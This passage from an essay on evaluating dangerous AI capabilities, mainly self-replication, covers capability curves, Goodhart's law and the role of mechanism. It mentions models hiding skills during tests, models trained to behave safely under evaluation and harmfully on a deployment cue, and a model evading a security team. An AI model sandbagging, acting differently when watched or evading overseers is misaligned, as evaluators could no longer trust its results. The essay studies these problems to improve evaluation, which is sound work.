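The third step responds to the common use of item response theory. Voudouris and colleagues consider this use circular because it defines difficulty as whatever systems fail at and ability as whatever predicts success. Adding other systems to the comparison can also change a system's estimated ability, even though the system itself stays the same.

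For replication, the evaluator might vary the number of unfamiliar faults a model must repair before its copy runs. Suppose the model succeeds in 94, 89, 80 and 67 percent of runs with one, two, three and four faults. Its odds of success roughly halve with each added fault, from 16 to 1 down to 2 to 1. If that trend continued, it would succeed about 11 percent of the time with eight faults. But the four measurements are also consistent with the model running out of working memory at six faults and always failing from there, or learning from the first few repairs and doing much better than 11 percent.

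Voudouris and colleagues hope to use such curves for tasks that are too dangerous to run. An evaluator would measure success on harmless tasks that share the relevant features and extend the curve to the dangerous ones. They compare this to engineers estimating a material's strength without pushing it to catastrophic failure. But tests that leave a steel part intact rely on records of many samples that engineers have pulled until the steel broke, and evaluators have no comparable record for dangerous capabilities.

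The proposal still improves on a single average because it requires the evaluator to state a hypothesis that later results can contradict, and it shows where a model's performance starts to fall. The underdetermination remains, though, because the evaluator has to choose which features to vary. Voudouris and colleagues accept that the main scientific challenge is finding features shared by harmless and dangerous tasks, and that nobody yet has a mature theory of what makes tasks hard for AI systems.

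### Goodhart's law and moving targets

Developers change their models in response to benchmarks, which can make the benchmarks less reliable. This is an example of *Goodhart's law*, the observation that a measure tends to become a worse guide to its target once people optimise for it. With dangerous capabilities, developers may want low scores. A developer could lower a model's score by training it to fail familiar replication tasks, while leaving it just as skilled at running servers and just as dangerous.

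*The Evaluation Trap* (Kalaitzidis, 2026) argues that benchmarks can also change how a field understands the capability they are supposed to measure. People first assume that success on a benchmark shows the broader capability. Developers then build systems that do well on it, and the field gradually comes to define the capability as what the benchmark tests. Under Goodhart's law, an outsider can expose the problem by comparing the score with the original target. In Kalaitzidis's loop, the field no longer has that target in mind, so no one thinks to make the comparison.

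*The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) supports a milder version of this argument. It says that sustained optimisation often makes the objectives set by benchmarks achievable, and suggests that AI systems may still be poor at learning over long periods partly because no strong benchmark tests for it. If so, benchmarks influence what researchers work on, which is more plausible than the claim that they change what researchers mean by their terms.

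Replication may be an example of the stronger effect. The later experiments dropped Wijk's requirement that a system earn money. If people now call a system a replicator because it copied files to a server that someone had prepared for it, the concept has narrowed. But Raizada and colleagues deliberately left out the requirement, so they at least had not forgotten it. Kalaitzidis's own evidence is an audit of one proposal, which can show that a claim doesn't match its tests but not that a whole field's concepts have changed over time.

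Kalaitzidis applies the four-step audit to a proposal by Emmanuel Dupoux, Yann LeCun and Jitendra Malik for AI systems that learn autonomously. The table shows one strand of that audit, alongside an illustration of how the same steps might apply to replication.

| Step | Autonomous learning | Replication |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Specify the claim | The system learns from the real world without people managing its training | The model keeps copies of itself running without human help |
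| Extract the theoretical assumptions | Learning means correcting errors through feedback from one's surroundings | Keeping copies running means coping with unforeseen problems |
| Derive what the system and its environment need | The system adjusts in real time as its surroundings respond | The model notices that a copy has failed and changes its approach |
| Check whether the test separates the capability from imitations | Disrupt the feedback and see whether learning changes | Change the server during the run and see whether the model adapts |

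Dupoux and colleagues suggest comparing how many trials a system and a person need to learn a new task. Kalaitzidis objects that a system could score well because of its earlier training, without the real-time learning that Dupoux and colleagues promise. A benchmark fails the audit if a system without the required mechanism can pass it, or if it can't single out a system that has the mechanism.

Kalaitzidis also says that people should reject the method if ordinary benchmarks predict behaviour in new conditions at least as well as tests derived from the audit. *The Evaluation Trap* reports no such comparison, and Kalaitzidis describes the audit's results as candidate criteria that still need empirical work.

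### Whether the mechanism matters

Requiring a particular mechanism makes more sense for claims about autonomous learning, which are partly claims about how a system works, than for claims about dangerous capabilities. If a model evades a security team for a month by trying thousands of memorised tricks, the team gains little from learning that the model never reasoned about what it was doing. A developer could also misuse this requirement to dismiss a worrying result as mere pattern matching.

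Kalaitzidis limits the audit to capabilities specified "at the level of mechanism rather than behavior", so it does not cover replication defined by its outcome. Voudouris and colleagues hold that one can measure a disposition without explaining it. For example, someone can find the force at which a glass breaks without knowing why.

Knowing the mechanism would still help predict what a model will do in untested conditions. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) argues that test results reliably predict later performance only if the model has the right internal mechanism, which its outputs can't reveal. It cites an experiment in which researchers trained models to behave safely under evaluation and harmfully when given a cue associated with deployment. Similarly, a model that repairs a copy by diagnosing the fault is more likely to cope with an unfamiliar server than one that repeats a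 memorised list of commands, even if both pass the same test.

Evidence about mechanism is most valuable when a model fails. A model that has copied itself across live servers has demonstrated the ability, regardless of how it did so. But when a model fails, it may lack the skill or be hiding it, and its behaviour may look the same either way. The filtered biology models described earlier are a rare case where researchers had good reason to think the knowledge was missing.

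Evaluators can currently rarely get evidence about the mechanism behind a model's result. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) holds that practically all useful safety assessments are behavioural, because researchers don't understand models' internals well enough to judge safety from them. If a developer had to identify the mechanism before acting on a dangerous result, it might never act.

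For dangerous capabilities, the audit's last step is more useful if the evaluator asks whether a harmless system could pass the test and whether a dangerous one could fail it, instead of asking about mechanism. Many of Kalaitzidis's checks, such as disrupting feedback or changing the context, require only observing the system's behavior. In a replication test, the evaluator could delete a copy without warning, close the account that paid for the server, or replace the software halfway through. A model that kept its copies running through all of this would warrant the same precautions whatever mechanism it used.
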